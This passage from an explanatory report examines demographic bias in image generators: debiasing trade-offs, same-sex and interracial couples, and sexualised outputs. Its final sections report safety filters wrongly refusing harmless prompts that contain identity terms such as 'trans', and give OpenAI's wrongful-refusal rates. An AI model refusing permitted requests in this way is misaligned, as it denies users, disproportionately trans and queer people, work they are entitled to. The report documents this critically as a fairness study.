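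A frontier compares methods on only two measures, so it can leave out other flaws. DeCoDi did best overall, but Bochernitsan and colleagues found that its pictures often looked distorted or cartoonish, which CLIP similarity did not detect. They suggest adding picture quality as a third measure.

### One number for bias and fidelity

Dai and colleagues combined the two goals in a single score:

$$S = 100 \times \text{mean}\left[\,Y\left(1 - \frac{b}{5}\right)\right]$$

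For each picture, *b* is the stereotype score from 0 to 5, and *Y* is 1 if the picture matches the neutral prompt and 0 if it doesn't. A picture that doesn't match the prompt gets no credit, even if it has no stereotypes.

Suppose a developer generates four pictures of a mover at each of three strengths. (These numbers are illustrative.)

| Steering | Stereotype scores | On prompt? | Credit per picture | *S* |
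|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 4, 3, 5 | Yes, yes, yes, yes | 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0 | 20 |
| Moderate | 2, 2, 1, 3 | Yes, yes, no, yes | 0.6, 0.6, 0, 0.4 | 40 |
| Strong | 1, 0, 0, 1 | Yes, no, no, no | 0.8, 0, 0, 0 | 20 |

Moderate steering scores highest here. No steering and strong steering get the same score, even though no steering gives four stereotyped movers and strong steering gives one good picture and three failures. Bochernitsan and colleagues object to combined scores because a single number hides the trade-off and fixes in advance how much each goal counts. *How Bias Binds* also uses a combined score, the harmonic mean of a fairness score and VQAScore, which weighs the two goals differently. A combined score is convenient for ranking many settings, but developers should look at both parts before choosing a setting.

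### The correct stereotype makes the difference

Dai and colleagues used *S* to compare rewriting with steering on all 1,831 neutral prompts, with three pictures each. The unmodified Qwen-Image scored 27.4. They varied how much information the system had about the stereotype each prompt evokes. The table shows the change in *S*, with steering at α = 2.

| What the system knew | Rewriting | Best steering result |
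|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.8 | Not tested |
| The closest match from a list of stereotypes | +2.9 | +1.8 |
| The closest match, with the correct one removed from the list | −1.2 | −1.7 |
| The correct stereotype | +8.6 | +9.5 |

The mover prompt shows why a general request to reduce stereotypes achieved so little. Without a named stereotype, the rewriter described a professional mover in work attire, which specifies clothes but leaves the gender to the image model. When the request named a stereotype about men, the rewriter added "regardless of gender" but still didn't specify a woman.

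The search found the correct stereotype for only 40% of prompts, even though the list consisted of the benchmark's own stereotypes and so always included it. For a prompt about a long-serving army commander, the correct entry contrasted intimidating with kind. When that entry was removed, the search returned one contrasting smartly dressed with scruffy. In a real product, many prompts would evoke a stereotype that isn't on any list, so the results with the correct entry removed may better predict how the method would perform.

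Every one of these settings that reduced bias, even with the correct stereotype, also produced fewer pictures that matched the prompt than the unmodified model did. At α = 2, only five of the 17 options in the full comparison are on the Pareto frontier: the unmodified model and four settings that used the correct stereotype. The choice among those five depends on how much prompt fidelity the developer will give up to reduce bias.

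The gains in *S* also depend on which model scores the pictures. Qwen3-VL both rewrote the prompts and scored the pictures, so the researchers used another model, InternVL3, to rescore the stereotypes in pictures from 297 of the scenes. Bias still fell under InternVL3's scoring, but *S* did not rise significantly for any of the four methods they rechecked. For steering with the explicit prompts, the change in *S* was +13.5 when Qwen3-VL scored the pictures and −2.5 when InternVL3 did, with a margin of error that includes zero.

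Most of this gap arises because the two judges scored the unmodified pictures differently. Qwen3-VL gave them an average stereotype score of 3.22, so a typical picture was worth about 0.36 of a point. InternVL3 gave them 1.65, which made a typical picture worth 0.67. Losing a picture that matched the prompt therefore lost nearly twice as many points under InternVL3, and there was less bias to remove. InternVL3's scores also correlated less well with the human volunteers' scores (0.46, compared with 0.76 for Qwen3-VL). The reduction in bias is therefore fairly well supported, but it is still unclear whether it outweighs the loss of fidelity.

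### Why other papers report almost no loss

Sambandham and Schön found almost no loss of fidelity, but Dai and colleagues found losses of 13 to 64 percentage points at α = 2 with the correct stereotype. Both results can be right, partly because the studies measured fidelity differently. Sambandham and Schön's models checked only whether the person had the right job, while Qwen3-VL checked for the subject, the action and the setting.

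If 20 of 100 steered pictures of a mover helping with a relocation showed a woman in overalls standing in an empty studio, all 100 could still pass a check of the person's job, but 20 would fail a check of the whole scene. The average CLIP similarity might barely change. If each of the 20 scored 0.05 lower, the average would fall by only 0.01.

The prompts also differed. "A photo portrait of a nurse" specifies little besides the job, so steering can disrupt few other details, whereas the scenes in IMPLICIT-Bench include actions and places.

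Some of the difference is probably real, because Sambandham and Schön changed one summary embedding and left the detailed one intact, while Dai and colleagues shifted the embedding of every word. The two studies' values of α also aren't comparable, because the directions have different lengths. In Dai and colleagues' study, steering with only the attributes at α = 1 lowered fidelity by just 2.4 points, so gentle steering did little harm in either study.

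Errors by the judge, Qwen3-VL, may account for some of the measured loss in prompt-following. If it is less likely to recognise a woman as a mover than a man, it will mark some correct pictures as failures. The volunteers rated stereotypes but not whether pictures matched their prompts, so nobody has ruled this out.

The human ratings of FairT2I fall between the two and show a small but visible drop in prompt-following. *FairImagen* also compares methods in general and lists prompt fidelity as a strength of prompt changes and fine-tuning, but not of editing embeddings.

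### Choosing a method

The choice depends first on what the developer can change, then on what users usually ask for.

| Situation | Reasonable first choice | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can only send prompts | Add a specific attribute, drawn from the target mix | An extra language model call, and added words that may alter the scene |
| Access to embeddings, mostly simple portraits | Stored directions, as in *Embedding Arithmetic* | Almost no extra computing, but α needs testing for each kind of job |
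| Access to embeddings, mostly detailed scenes | Gentle steering with texts that differ only in the attribute | A smaller reduction in bias |
| Control of the weights, with one target for many requests | Fine-tuning | Training time, and a target that is hard to change later |
| Several people in one picture | A prompt that describes each person separately | Attribute leakage |
| Words or context already settle who belongs in the picture | No change | The system has to recognise these prompts reliably |

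For an open prompt about one person, naming the attribute in the prompt is a good place to start, even when the developer has full access to the model. It scored better on bias than FairImagen in the FairImagen paper's own test, it works with any target demographic mix, and a person can read the prompt to see what changed. Steering makes more sense when the model ignores the added word, or when a language model call would slow the product too much.

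Before choosing a strength, a developer can run a sample of real user prompts at several settings and decide on the lowest acceptable prompt fidelity. Based on Dai and colleagues' results with the correct stereotype, a developer who requires at least 80% fidelity would choose rewriting, which has a stereotype score of 2.60. One who accepts 70% would choose steering with only the attributes at α = 2, which lowers the score to 2.18.

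## What image generators draw when asked for a couple

Most tests of stereotypes in generated images assess one person at a time. A picture of a couple also shows who is paired with whom, and the usual counts don't measure that. Suppose a model draws 100 couples, each a man and a woman. The pictures contain 100 men and 100 women, so the gender entropy is 1, the best possible score, although no picture shows two men or two women. Similarly, 50 white couples and 50 Black couples would give an even racial mix without a single mixed-race couple. To measure pairings, a developer has to label and count the couples as well as the people.

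The early evidence consisted of examples. Bianchi and colleagues reported in 2022 that Stable Diffusion drew only straight-looking couples for the prompts "a happy couple" and "a happy family". They argued that such pictures present different-sex couples as the norm and so add to minority stress, the extra strain that stigma and discrimination put on LGBTQ+ people.

### "A romantic couple" on Flux

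A larger study, *Exclusive Flux* (2025) by Vonderhaar, Taylor and colleagues, counted the pairs in images from Fluxmania V, a variant of the image model Flux from the model-sharing site CivitAI. The researchers wrote 30 prompts and generated 160 images from each, 4,800 in total. Every prompt asked for "a photo taken with a Nikon Z9" of a romantic couple or group. The researchers changed one phrase at a time so they could trace any change in the pictures to that phrase.

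They sorted the pictures into five categories by how the people looked: two women, two men, a man and a woman, a couple with at least one person who looked non-binary, and "other", which was mostly pictures of more or fewer than two people.

The plain prompt for a romantic couple produced 155 man–woman couples (96.9%), five pairs of women and no pairs of men. Adding a place, a nationality, an age or a family made little difference for 13 of 15 prompts, with the man–woman share staying between 93.8% and 98.8%.

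The researchers chose nationalities with different levels of acceptance of same-sex couples. Morocco punishes same-sex relationships with up to three years in prison, while the Netherlands is much more accepting. Yet the share of pictures showing a man and a woman was 95.6% for Moroccan couples and 98.1% for Dutch ones. The difference is four pictures in 160, which could easily be chance.

The share of pictures showing a man and a woman fell most, to 75% (120 of 160), when the prompt mentioned a Pride parade. Of the other 40 pictures, 17 showed two women, 11 showed two men, and 12 included someone who looked non-binary. Adding "with their family" lowered the man–woman share to 88.8%, but mainly because 12 pictures showed one adult or more than two.

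Pairs of men were especially rare. Excluding the Pride parade, prompts that didn't mention sexuality or gender produced 41 pairs of women and 12 pairs of men in 2,400 pictures.

### Asking for a same-sex couple

In a second experiment, Vonderhaar and colleagues described the couple's gender or sexuality in the prompt. The rows below omit pictures with a non-binary-looking person or the wrong number of people, so some rows total less than 100%.

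| Description in the prompt | Two men | Two women | A man and a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| "Same-sex" | 8.8% | 5.0% | 82.5% |
| "Same-gender" | 0.6% | 4.4% | 92.5% |
| "Of the same gender" | 3.1% | 2.5% | 92.5% |
| "Same-gender loving" | 3.1% | 4.4% | 88.8% |
| "Non-heterosexual" | 4.4% | 2.5% | 92.5% |
| "Gay" | 79.4% | 0% | 17.5% |
| "Lesbian" | 0% | 74.4% | 24.4% |
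| "Two male-presenting people" | 48.8% | 0.6% | 48.1% |
| "Two female-presenting people" | 0% | 74.4% | 23.8% |
| "Queer" | 35.6% | 0.6% | 57.5% |
| "LGBTQ+" | 13.8% | 1.9% | 80.6% |
| "Of sexual minorities" | 13.8% | 0% | 83.1% |
| "Non-binary" | 6.3% | 4.4% | 85.6% |

Using "same-sex" in the prompt mostly produced pornographic pictures of men with women, probably because the model responded to "sex" without connecting it to "same". Replacing the phrase with "same-gender" reduced the pornography, but the share of pictures showing a man with a woman rose to 92.5%, only about four points below the share for the plain prompt.

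"Gay" and "lesbian" worked much better, perhaps because people use those words more often in captions. About one in six images generated for "gay couple" and one in four for "lesbian couple" still showed a man and a woman.

Broad terms produced far more pairs of men than pairs of women. "Queer" produced 57 pairs of men and one pair of women, and "LGBTQ+" produced 22 pairs of men and three of women. Almost any prompt that didn't mention sexuality was more likely to produce two women than "queer" was.

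Some of the man–woman pictures in the table may be correct. A queer or LGBTQ+ couple can be a man and a woman, for example if one of them is bisexual. A non-binary person can look conventionally masculine or feminine, so the 85.6% for "non-binary" isn't a failure rate. But a same-sex couple can't be a man and a woman, so the 82.5% for that prompt is close to a failure rate.

The researchers also asked for "a romantic polyamorous group". Half of the pictures still showed one man and one woman, and at most 31.3% showed more than two adults.

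The prompts leave out some of the most obvious wordings, such as "two men" or "a man and his husband". "Male-presenting" is an academic term that few photo captions contain, so the study may understate how often an ordinary request for two men would succeed on this model.

### Nudity, and other limits of the Flux study

The model also drew men in same-sex pairs undressed more often. Across both experiments, 54.4% of them were partly or fully nude, compared with 14.7% of the men in man–woman pairs. Many of the men in same-sex pairs were shirtless in settings that gave no reason for it. The researchers connect this to a long history of hypersexualising gay men. Of the pictures of polyamorous groups, 59.6% showed at least one person partly or fully nude.

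The large gap between 54.4% and 14.7% could come from the wording of the prompts as well as the gender of the couples. By the study's percentages, 262 of the 372 pairs of men came from three prompts: "gay", "queer" and "two male-presenting people". About three in five of the man–woman couples came from prompts that didn't mention gender or sexuality. If the training data contained many pornographic images with "gay" in the caption, the word could have produced the nudity.

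A fairer test would compare couples from a single prompt, such as "two male-presenting people", which produced 78 pairs of men and 77 man–woman couples. But the paper doesn't break the nudity figures down by prompt. The cause makes no difference to someone who typed "a gay couple" to get a picture for a wedding invitation, but it matters to a developer because a problem with one word needs a different fix from a problem with all pictures of two men.

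Judging gender by appearance may also have affected the counts. Vonderhaar and colleagues found that in 96.9% of the pairs of women, both women looked conventionally feminine. This surprised them, because a common stereotype pairs a feminine woman with a masculine one. But someone who sorts people by conventional looks could easily mistake a masculine woman for a man and record a man–woman couple. This would lower the count of female pairs and raise the share in which both women look feminine. They report no check of how often two people would label the same picture the same way.

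Finally, the study covers only one variant of one model. Customising a model can change its defaults, so the original Flux might give different results, as might the newer FLUX.2 or a commercial generator that rewrites prompts. The contrast between "same-sex" and "gay" depends on how this model's text encoder handles those words, so it is probably one of the results least likely to carry over to other models.

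### A skewed default or a disobeyed request?

The Flux results support the complaint that the model draws too few same-sex couples when the prompt doesn't specify the couple's genders. They also support a separate complaint, that it draws a man and a woman when the user has asked for a different pairing.

Whether the default is a problem depends on the distribution the model should match. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of a country's couples are same-sex. A model that matched this would draw about three same-sex couples in 160 pictures, and Fluxmania drew five for the plain prompt. Five is a small count, compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 7%. Pooling the 15 prompts without the Pride parade gives a more precise estimate of 2.2%.

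If the target were 2% same-sex couples, the model's overall default would be about right, but it would still draw too few pairs of men. It drew 41 pairs of women and only 12 of men, a split far too uneven to be chance if the two are equally common. If the target were 5%, the model would draw less than half as many same-sex couples as it should.

Official statistics can narrow the range of reasonable targets for the share of same-sex couples, but they don't determine a single correct one. Household counts usually cover only couples who live together, while "a romantic couple" also includes people who are dating. Some people won't tell a survey about a same-sex relationship, especially where it is dangerous. Vonderhaar and colleagues declined to name a correct share because such populations are hard to measure and the social climate keeps changing. They asked only that same-sex couples appear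 more than 0% of the time for ordinary prompts and most of the time when the user asks for them.

As with the nurses, matching the population would make little visible difference. If 2% of pictures showed same-sex couples, someone who generated four pictures would get only man–woman couples 92% of the time. At 5%, this would happen 81% of the time. Users would see a difference if the model drew two men, two women, and a man and a woman equally often, but two-thirds of the couples would then be same-sex, far above any plausible population share.

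For a general-purpose product, it seems reasonable to draw same-sex couples modestly more often than they occur in the population, and more often still in settings where they are more likely, such as a Pride parade. Plenty of straight couples attend Pride parades, so showing them in 75% of images isn't obviously an error, as drawing a man and a woman for "a lesbian couple" would be. A developer would have to estimate the right figure, since national statistics on couples don't describe who goes to parades.

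A user who types "a same-sex couple" should get a picture of one, even if only one couple in 1,000 were same-sex. The 82.5% of pictures that showed a man and a woman in response to these explicit requests therefore failed to follow the prompt, whatever the target distribution.

Image generators also fail users when they refuse a prompt. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues, 2025) describes a queer artist who tried 24 times to make pictures of "intimacy" with DALL-E 3. The moderation system blocked five of the attempts.

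### Weddings, families and race

The same distinction applies to a couple's race. One of the neutral prompts Dai and colleagues tested asks for a woman in a wedding dress beside a groom at an outdoor ceremony. It specifies the gender of both people but not their race. In the published example, GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2, Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3 all drew a white couple.

This example uses one prompt and shows one picture per model, so it can't establish a rate. The result is also what we would expect from the models' general default. Balestri, in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, found that about 96% of the people in pictures from two slightly older commercial models looked white. If each partner independently had a 96% chance of looking white, 92% of couples would be entirely white, and all four models would draw a white couple 72% of the time. The example therefore confirms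 that the default extends to couples in current models, but it doesn't show that weddings make it stronger.

Older models show a similar pattern for weddings and families. For *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, Porikli and Porikli (2025) generated more than 16,000 images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux-1, and people labelled them. When prompted with "people getting married", Flux-1 tended to draw white couples in Western settings.

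Their figures for families show that the tone of a prompt can change the apparent ethnicity of the people drawn. When a prompt described a family positively, 90% of the people Stable Diffusion drew looked white and none looked Latino. When the description was negative, 29% looked white and 40% looked Latino. An average over all family prompts would have hidden this difference. It is arguably more harmful than drawing only white people by default, because it associates Latino families with negative descriptions.

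Image search has a related problem, so generators are probably not the only source of these pictures. Santonocito (2026), in *Cis-heteronormative couples in Google Images*, concluded that search results in both Italy and Britain systematically reproduce conventional man–woman couples. Models trained on web images are likely to encounter the same pattern.

A prompt rewriter can add stereotypes about where a couple or family lives. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) tested the rewriters in DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5. They wrote 280 basic prompts on 14 subjects, including 20 on relationships and 20 on family structures. They submitted each prompt once in English without naming a country, and again for 31 combinations of language and place.

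The rewriters tended to add the same few words for a place, whatever the subject. Prompts set in Finland gained words such as "snow" and "pine", even when they were about family life. For Swiss and Nordic settings, at least one of the ten most distinctive words appeared in 77% to 96% of the rewritten prompts.

Urman and colleagues tested whether the rewriting caused the stereotyped pictures by giving both the original and the rewritten prompts to two open models that have no rewriter. For Britain, Australia, India and the United States, the rewritten prompts produced pictures with more cultural markers, such as pubs for Britain and kangaroos for Australia. A user who asks for a family in Helsinki may therefore get a snowy forest because the rewriter added one to the prompt. The study measured words and objects, so it doesn't show which people the models paired.

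Choosing a target for mixed-race couples takes some care, because a mix for individuals doesn't translate directly into one for pairs. Suppose the target is 60% white, 20% Black and 20% Asian people, and a system picks each partner separately. The share of couples from two different groups would be:

$$1 - (0.6^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.2^2) = 0.56$$

People tend to marry within their own group more often than they would if paired at random, so a 56% share of mixed couples would be too high for most real populations. But if the system always gave both partners the same race, it would draw no mixed couples. A developer who wants to match official statistics needs figures for couples and has to set the share of each kind of pair directly.

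As with same-sex couples, how common a pairing is stops mattering once the user asks for it. Luo and colleagues tested eight image models, most of them versions or relatives of Stable Diffusion. In their published examples, the models failed to draw "one East Asian husband with one White wife" but managed the reverse pairing. Nover, in *AI struggles with gender and race*, describes a test in which Meta's image generator reportedly did much the same.

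All eight models did poorly on prompts about social relations, which Luo and colleagues attribute to a shortage of varied training pictures with several people. Part of the failure is therefore a general weakness at giving the right attributes to the right person, but that weakness should affect both pairings about equally. A model that can draw a white husband with an East Asian wife can handle two races in one picture, so its failure to draw an East Asian husband with a white wife looks like a stereotype about who marries whom. The evidence would be stronger with a failure rate for each pairing and with newer models.

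### Why sexual orientation is hard to score

Viewers can usually see whether a pictured couple looks like two men, two women, or a man and a woman, but a picture of one person normally doesn't show that person's sexual orientation. Dai and colleagues encountered this problem with the 25 scenes in IMPLICIT-Bench that concern sexual orientation. One neutral prompt is "A man painting on a canvas in an art studio", and its two explicit versions ask for a gay man and a straight man.

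When asked which of the two orientations a neutral picture showed, the VLM judge Qwen3-VL answered "neither" 91% of the time, and GPT-5.4 95%. For gender, the figures were 27% and 44%. Explicit prompts helped very little. Qwen3-VL recognised the requested orientation in both explicit pictures for only 8% of matched pairs, and GPT-5.4 for 5%.

The stereotype scores lead to the same conclusion. Dai and colleagues measured the gap between the scores of the two explicit pictures as a multiple of how much the scores normally vary. The gap was at least 2.0 for race, gender, profession and age, but 1.05 for sexual orientation. When a third judge, InternVL3, scored a subset of the pictures, the gap for sexual orientation fell to 0.05, meaning that it scored "gay" and "straight" pictures almost the same.

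The researchers kept these scenes in the benchmark only as diagnostic cases, and they caution that the labels aren't evidence about anyone's identity.

A couple prompt avoids part of this problem, since a judge can check whether an image generated from "two women getting married" shows two women. The image still doesn't show either person's orientation, because a bisexual woman may be married to a man. A developer should therefore record the visible pair and leave labels such as "gay" or "heterosexual" out of the results.

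For a picture of a lone painter, "neither" is usually the right answer, because a gay man at an easel looks like any other man at an easel. A model could make the two prompts easy to tell apart only by adding a visible sign, such as a rainbow flag or a stereotyped way of dressing, so a developer who rewarded it for passing that test would train it to stereotype.

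## Reducing stereotypes in images of couples and intimate scenes

A mitigation that works on pictures of one person can fail on pictures of two. It may produce an unrealistic mix of couples, or the image model may give one partner the race intended for the other. Pictures of couples may also show them hugging, kissing or sharing a bed, so they are more likely than a portrait of a nurse to trigger a safety filter.

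### Balancing pairs instead of people

The simplest way to vary a couple is to pick each partner's gender and race separately. If each partner is equally likely to be a man or a woman, half of all couples will be same-sex. If each is equally likely to belong to any of FairFace's seven racial categories, 86% of couples will be mixed:

$$1 - 7 \times \left(\frac{1}{7}\right)^2 = \frac{6}{7} \approx 0.86$$

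Neither mix resembles any real population of couples.

*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, 2026) aims to fix a problem with the pair's earlier method, which tended to push everyone in a picture towards the same group. The new method leaves the first few denoising steps unchanged. A small detector then finds each person in the model's attention maps, which record how strongly each part of the unfinished picture relates to the others. By default, the system chooses a gender and race at random for each person separately. For the next six steps, it runs the model an extra time for each person, with the embedding shifted towards that person's group, and applies the change only to the area the person occupies.

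The researchers tested this on pictures of two to four people at work. They scored the variety within each picture from 0 (everyone is the same race and gender) to 1 (as varied as possible). On FLUX.1-dev, the average was 0.52 without steering, 0.29 with the same shift for everyone and 0.79 with a separate shift for each person. CLIP similarity fell only slightly, from 0.321 to 0.318. Human raters found the new pictures more diverse than the unsteered ones in 88.5% of comparisons and were about evenly split on which matched the prompt better. For two people, the extra runs increased generation time from 7.8 to 12.3 seconds.

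That score would mislead a developer who used it for couples. A white man with a white woman scores a perfect 1, because "white man" and "white woman" count as different groups, while two white women score 0. A model that drew only couples of a white man and a white woman would therefore get a perfect score. The random assignment has the opposite problem, because with four equally likely racial groups and two equally likely genders, only one couple in eight would be a man and a woman of the same race.

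The method also steers people whose attributes the user has already specified. For example, it could turn one of the brides in "two women getting married" into a man. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön warn that it would change some of the people in "four male doctors", and they suggest adding a step that checks the prompt and turns off steering where the user has specified an attribute.

A better approach for couples is to choose the type of pair first, from a target distribution over couples, and then fill in each person. The table compares the two approaches using the earlier illustrative target of 60% white, 20% Black and 20% Asian people. The right-hand column assumes the developer wants 20% of couples to be mixed-race.

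| Kind of couple | Each partner picked separately | Pair picked first |
|---|---|---|
| Both white | 36% | 52% |
| Both Black | 4% | 14% |
| Both Asian | 4% | 14% |
| White and Black | 24% | 8% |
| White and Asian | 24% | 8% |
| Black and Asian | 8% | 4% |
| **All mixed couples** | **56%** | **20%** |

Both columns contain the same 60–20–20 mix of individuals.

Gender works the same way. A target of 90% man–woman couples, 5% pairs of men and 5% pairs of women still gives equal numbers of men and women overall. The developer should choose the gender pairing before the races, because the two are related. In 2022, about 19% of married man–woman couples and 31% of married same-sex couples in the US were interracial, according to Census figures.

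The last step is to decide which partner is of which race. A white and Asian couple could be a white man with an Asian woman or the reverse, and a system that doesn't specify will get whichever pairing the image model defaults to. A prompt rewriter could turn "a couple cooking dinner" into "an Asian man and his white wife cooking dinner". The result then depends on whether the image model draws both people correctly.

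### When one partner's race spreads to the other

Image models often fail at this because of attribute leakage. In OpenAI's example, leakage made the violinist look Asian like the guitarist beside her. This didn't contradict the prompt, which didn't specify her race, but it would have been an error if the prompt had said she was white.

Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön attribute leakage to attention, the mechanism that lets each part of a picture use information from the prompt's words and from other parts of the picture. Attention doesn't restrict the word "Asian" to one of the two people, so their features can blend during denoising.

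The best-known example is from Meta's image generator in April 2024. According to VentureBeat, Mia Sato of The Verge tried "dozens of times" to get a picture of an East Asian man with a white woman, but the tool kept drawing two Asian people. It drew a mixed couple only once, when asked for an Asian woman with a white husband, and it made the husband noticeably older than his wife.

CNN then ran its own test. Thorbecke, in *Meta’s AI image generator really struggles with the concept of interracial couples*, reported these results:

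| Request | What the tool drew |
|---|---|
| An Asian man with a white wife | An East Asian man and woman |
| An Asian woman with a white husband | An East Asian man and woman |
| A Black woman with a white husband | Black couples |
| An Asian woman and her Caucasian friend | Two Asian women |
| A Black woman and her Asian friend | Two Black women |
| A Black Jewish man and his Asian wife | The couple requested |
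| An interracial couple | Nothing (the tool refused) |

Requests for friends failed too, so a stereotype about who marries whom can't be the whole explanation. In all four requests that included a white person, that person was missing from the images. This fits Nizam and Davis's suggestion that words for light skin have little effect on a picture.

A stereotype may still have contributed. After many more attempts, CNN got two mixed couples with a white partner, and the white partner was the man in both. Luo and colleagues later found the same pattern in their examples. But CNN's two pictures are weak evidence because it didn't report how many attempts it made.

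A week after the first report, NextShark's *Meta’s AI finally imagines an Asian man and a white woman together* (2024) found that simple prompts such as "Asian husband and white wife" now worked with the tool. But when the prompt mentioned a wedding day, the supposedly white woman's race varied from picture to picture. Adding "family" made the results worse, and NextShark couldn't get a picture of the couple with a child. The tool also sometimes put people in traditional Asian clothing that nobody had requested.

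Meta didn't explain what had changed. It referred CNN to an older blog post in which the company said it was taking steps to reduce bias. If Meta made a fix, it seems to have helped mainly with short prompts about two people. A developer who fixes a publicised failure should therefore test longer versions of the same request, with other people and other settings.

Similar errors occur in images of people who aren't couples. AlgorithmWatch's *Some image generators produce more problematic stereotypes than others* reported that none of the tools it tested could draw a dark-skinned doctor with a light-skinned child. The prompts implied skin colour through places, Ghana for the doctor and Oslo for the child, which made them harder to follow than prompts that named it. AlgorithmWatch tried several other prompts and got the same result.

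Luo and colleagues tested only older open models, so it is unclear whether the leading commercial models still fail on mixed couples. Newer models follow complicated prompts better in general, but that may not be enough to overcome a strong default.

The simplest way to reduce leakage is to state every relevant attribute for both partners. Luo and colleagues also used position cues such as "at left" to show which description belonged to which person, but the models still did poorly. Bounded Attention confines each description to a box in the picture, but someone has to draw the boxes first. Separate steering for each person avoids that step because the detector finds the people automatically.

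### Sexualised pictures that nobody asked for

Two studies from 2023 found that image models of the time produced sexual content that prompts hadn't requested. In *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate 50 pictures per prompt, with prompts such as "a front-facing photo of a woman from India". An automatic detector then scored how likely each picture was to be "sexy", meaning sexually explicit but not pornographic.

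| Prompt | Average "sexy" score |
|---|---|
| A woman from Venezuela | 0.77 |
| A woman from Mexico | 0.62 |
| A woman from India | 0.39 |
| A woman from the USA | 0.32 |
| A woman from the UK | 0.16 |
| A woman from Ethiopia | 0.14 |
| A woman from Japan | 0.13 |

The score for "a man" was 0.04. Women from the four Latin American countries in the published table all scored above 0.6, but Ethiopian and Japanese women scored slightly lower than British women. The results show a strong stereotype about Latin American women and a weaker one about Indian women, rather than a uniform pattern for all women of colour.

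The exact scores are doubtful. The detector is supposed to divide a total probability of 1 among five categories, but the average "sexy" and "neutral" scores for Colombian women add up to 1.24. Stable Diffusion's own filter had also replaced 17 of the 150 pictures of Colombian, Venezuelan and Peruvian women with black squares. Ghosh and Caliskan think the scores would have been higher without the filter.

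They also informally tried Safe Latent Diffusion, a version of the model that suppresses sexual and other inappropriate content. Prompts that had scored between 0.6 and 0.8 dropped to between 0.4 and 0.5, but the women in those prompts still scored higher than American women did without any mitigation. A developer who looked only at the total amount of sexual content could miss this remaining gap between groups.

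The other study, *Stereotypes and Smut* (Ungless, Ross and Lauscher, 2023), put different gender identity terms into the same ten prompt templates, including "person at a corporate event" and people enjoying a public park. Annotators labelled 984 pictures from DALL·E mini, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5, and found actual or implied nudity in 12% of those for trans terms and 14% of those for "two-spirit", an identity term used by some Indigenous people in North America. Both rates were significantly higher than for plain words such as "man" and "woman".

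Prompts with explicitly cisgender terms, meaning terms for people who aren't transgender, also produced nudity in 8% of pictures. Ungless and colleagues suggest that the word "gender" may have triggered it, much as "same-sex" produced pornography in the Flux study. If so, a prompt rewriter could avoid some of the problem by replacing particular words. Most of the people the researchers surveyed, who weren't cisgender, rejected simple rules for limiting offensive content. Respondents preferred carefully chosen training data, a say for their community and the ability to customise the results.

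For DALL·E 3, released later in 2023, OpenAI used a more elaborate remedy for the suggestive pictures that harmless prompts, such as one about a picnic, occasionally produced. A classifier checked the finished picture. If it flagged the picture as suggestive, the system submitted the prompt again with a special marker. At each denoising step, the system then adjusted the new picture to make the same classifier less likely to flag it.

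With this method, the rate of suggestive or borderline pictures fell to 0.7% on a set of prompts OpenAI designed to provoke them. The company didn't give a starting rate with that figure, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Regenerating the picture should serve users better than blocking it, because someone who asked for a picture of a picnic still gets one.

The remedy depends on the classifier, which OpenAI had to improve considerably. The first version learned from labels based mainly on the prompts, but a prompt that sounds unsafe can produce a harmless picture. This classifier also missed small offensive areas in otherwise ordinary pictures. OpenAI corrected many of the labels and created new training examples by pasting suggestive images into part of harmless ones. It pasted harmless images into others so that the classifier couldn't just learn to spot the pasting. On 64 difficult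 pictures, the detection rate rose from 1.6% to 78.1%. On another test set, the share of harmless pictures wrongly flagged fell from 22.3% to 10.4%.

OpenAI didn't break those false alarms down by who was in the picture. If the classifier flags a male couple in swimming trunks on a beach more often than a man and a woman in swimwear, the system will change the male couple's pictures more often, perhaps by adding clothes or moving the men apart. The user would get a picture that follows the prompt less closely and wouldn't know why.

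### Unequal refusals

Safety systems can also refuse harmless requests because they contain a word for someone's identity. Ungless and colleagues asked DALL·E 2 for portraits of a smiling person stroking a dog on a couch. It refused some of the prompts that described the person as trans, transgender or cisgender, but accepted those that said only "man", "woman" or "person". The researchers think the filter reacted to "stroking" together with a gender term. Even though the filter also blocked "cisgender", this mostly affects trans people, because few users would specify that a person is cisgender.

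Taylor and colleagues found a similar pattern in DALL·E 3 when they studied queer artists in the United States. The system rejected 401 of the artists' 2,092 prompts, about 19%. A statistical model linked "lgbtqia" and "female" with refusal and "male" with acceptance. These are only correlations, and "female" may, for example, have appeared more often in prompts about nudity. The artists also chose the prompts themselves, often to push the system's limits, and the researchers caution that the study isn't a comprehensive audit.

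The artist who tried to make pictures of "intimacy" also noticed that none of the 19 that got past the filter showed a same-sex couple. Even if the model drew same-sex couples in one of every 20 such pictures on average, a set of 19 would contain none about 38% of the time, so a developer would need many more pictures to measure how often the model shows them by default.

OpenAI published figures for wrongful refusals in its 2025 documentation for GPT-4o's image generation. It used prompts about erotic content from an automated system and from human testers trying to get around the rules. The table converts OpenAI's scores into error rates.

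| Test prompts | Safeguards | Unsafe pictures | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 364 from human testers | Filters on the image tool | 2.9% | 8.8% |
| 364 from human testers | Filters, plus refusals by the chatbot | 2.1% | 11.6% |
| 927 generated automatically | Filters on the image tool | 1.0% | 12.5% |
| 927 generated automatically | Filters, plus refusals by the chatbot | 0.8% | 14.1% |

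On the human testers' prompts, letting the chatbot refuse requests reduced unsafe pictures by 0.8 percentage points and increased wrongful refusals by 2.8 points. OpenAI may consider that worthwhile, since one unsafe picture can do more harm than one wrongful refusal.

These rates don't describe ordinary use. On prompts that reflected real-world use, OpenAI reported wrongful refusals of less than 1% across all its safety categories. OpenAI didn't make clear whether the table's percentages are of all the test prompts or only of those its rules allow. If they are of all the prompts, the refusal rate for allowed prompts is higher than the table shows.

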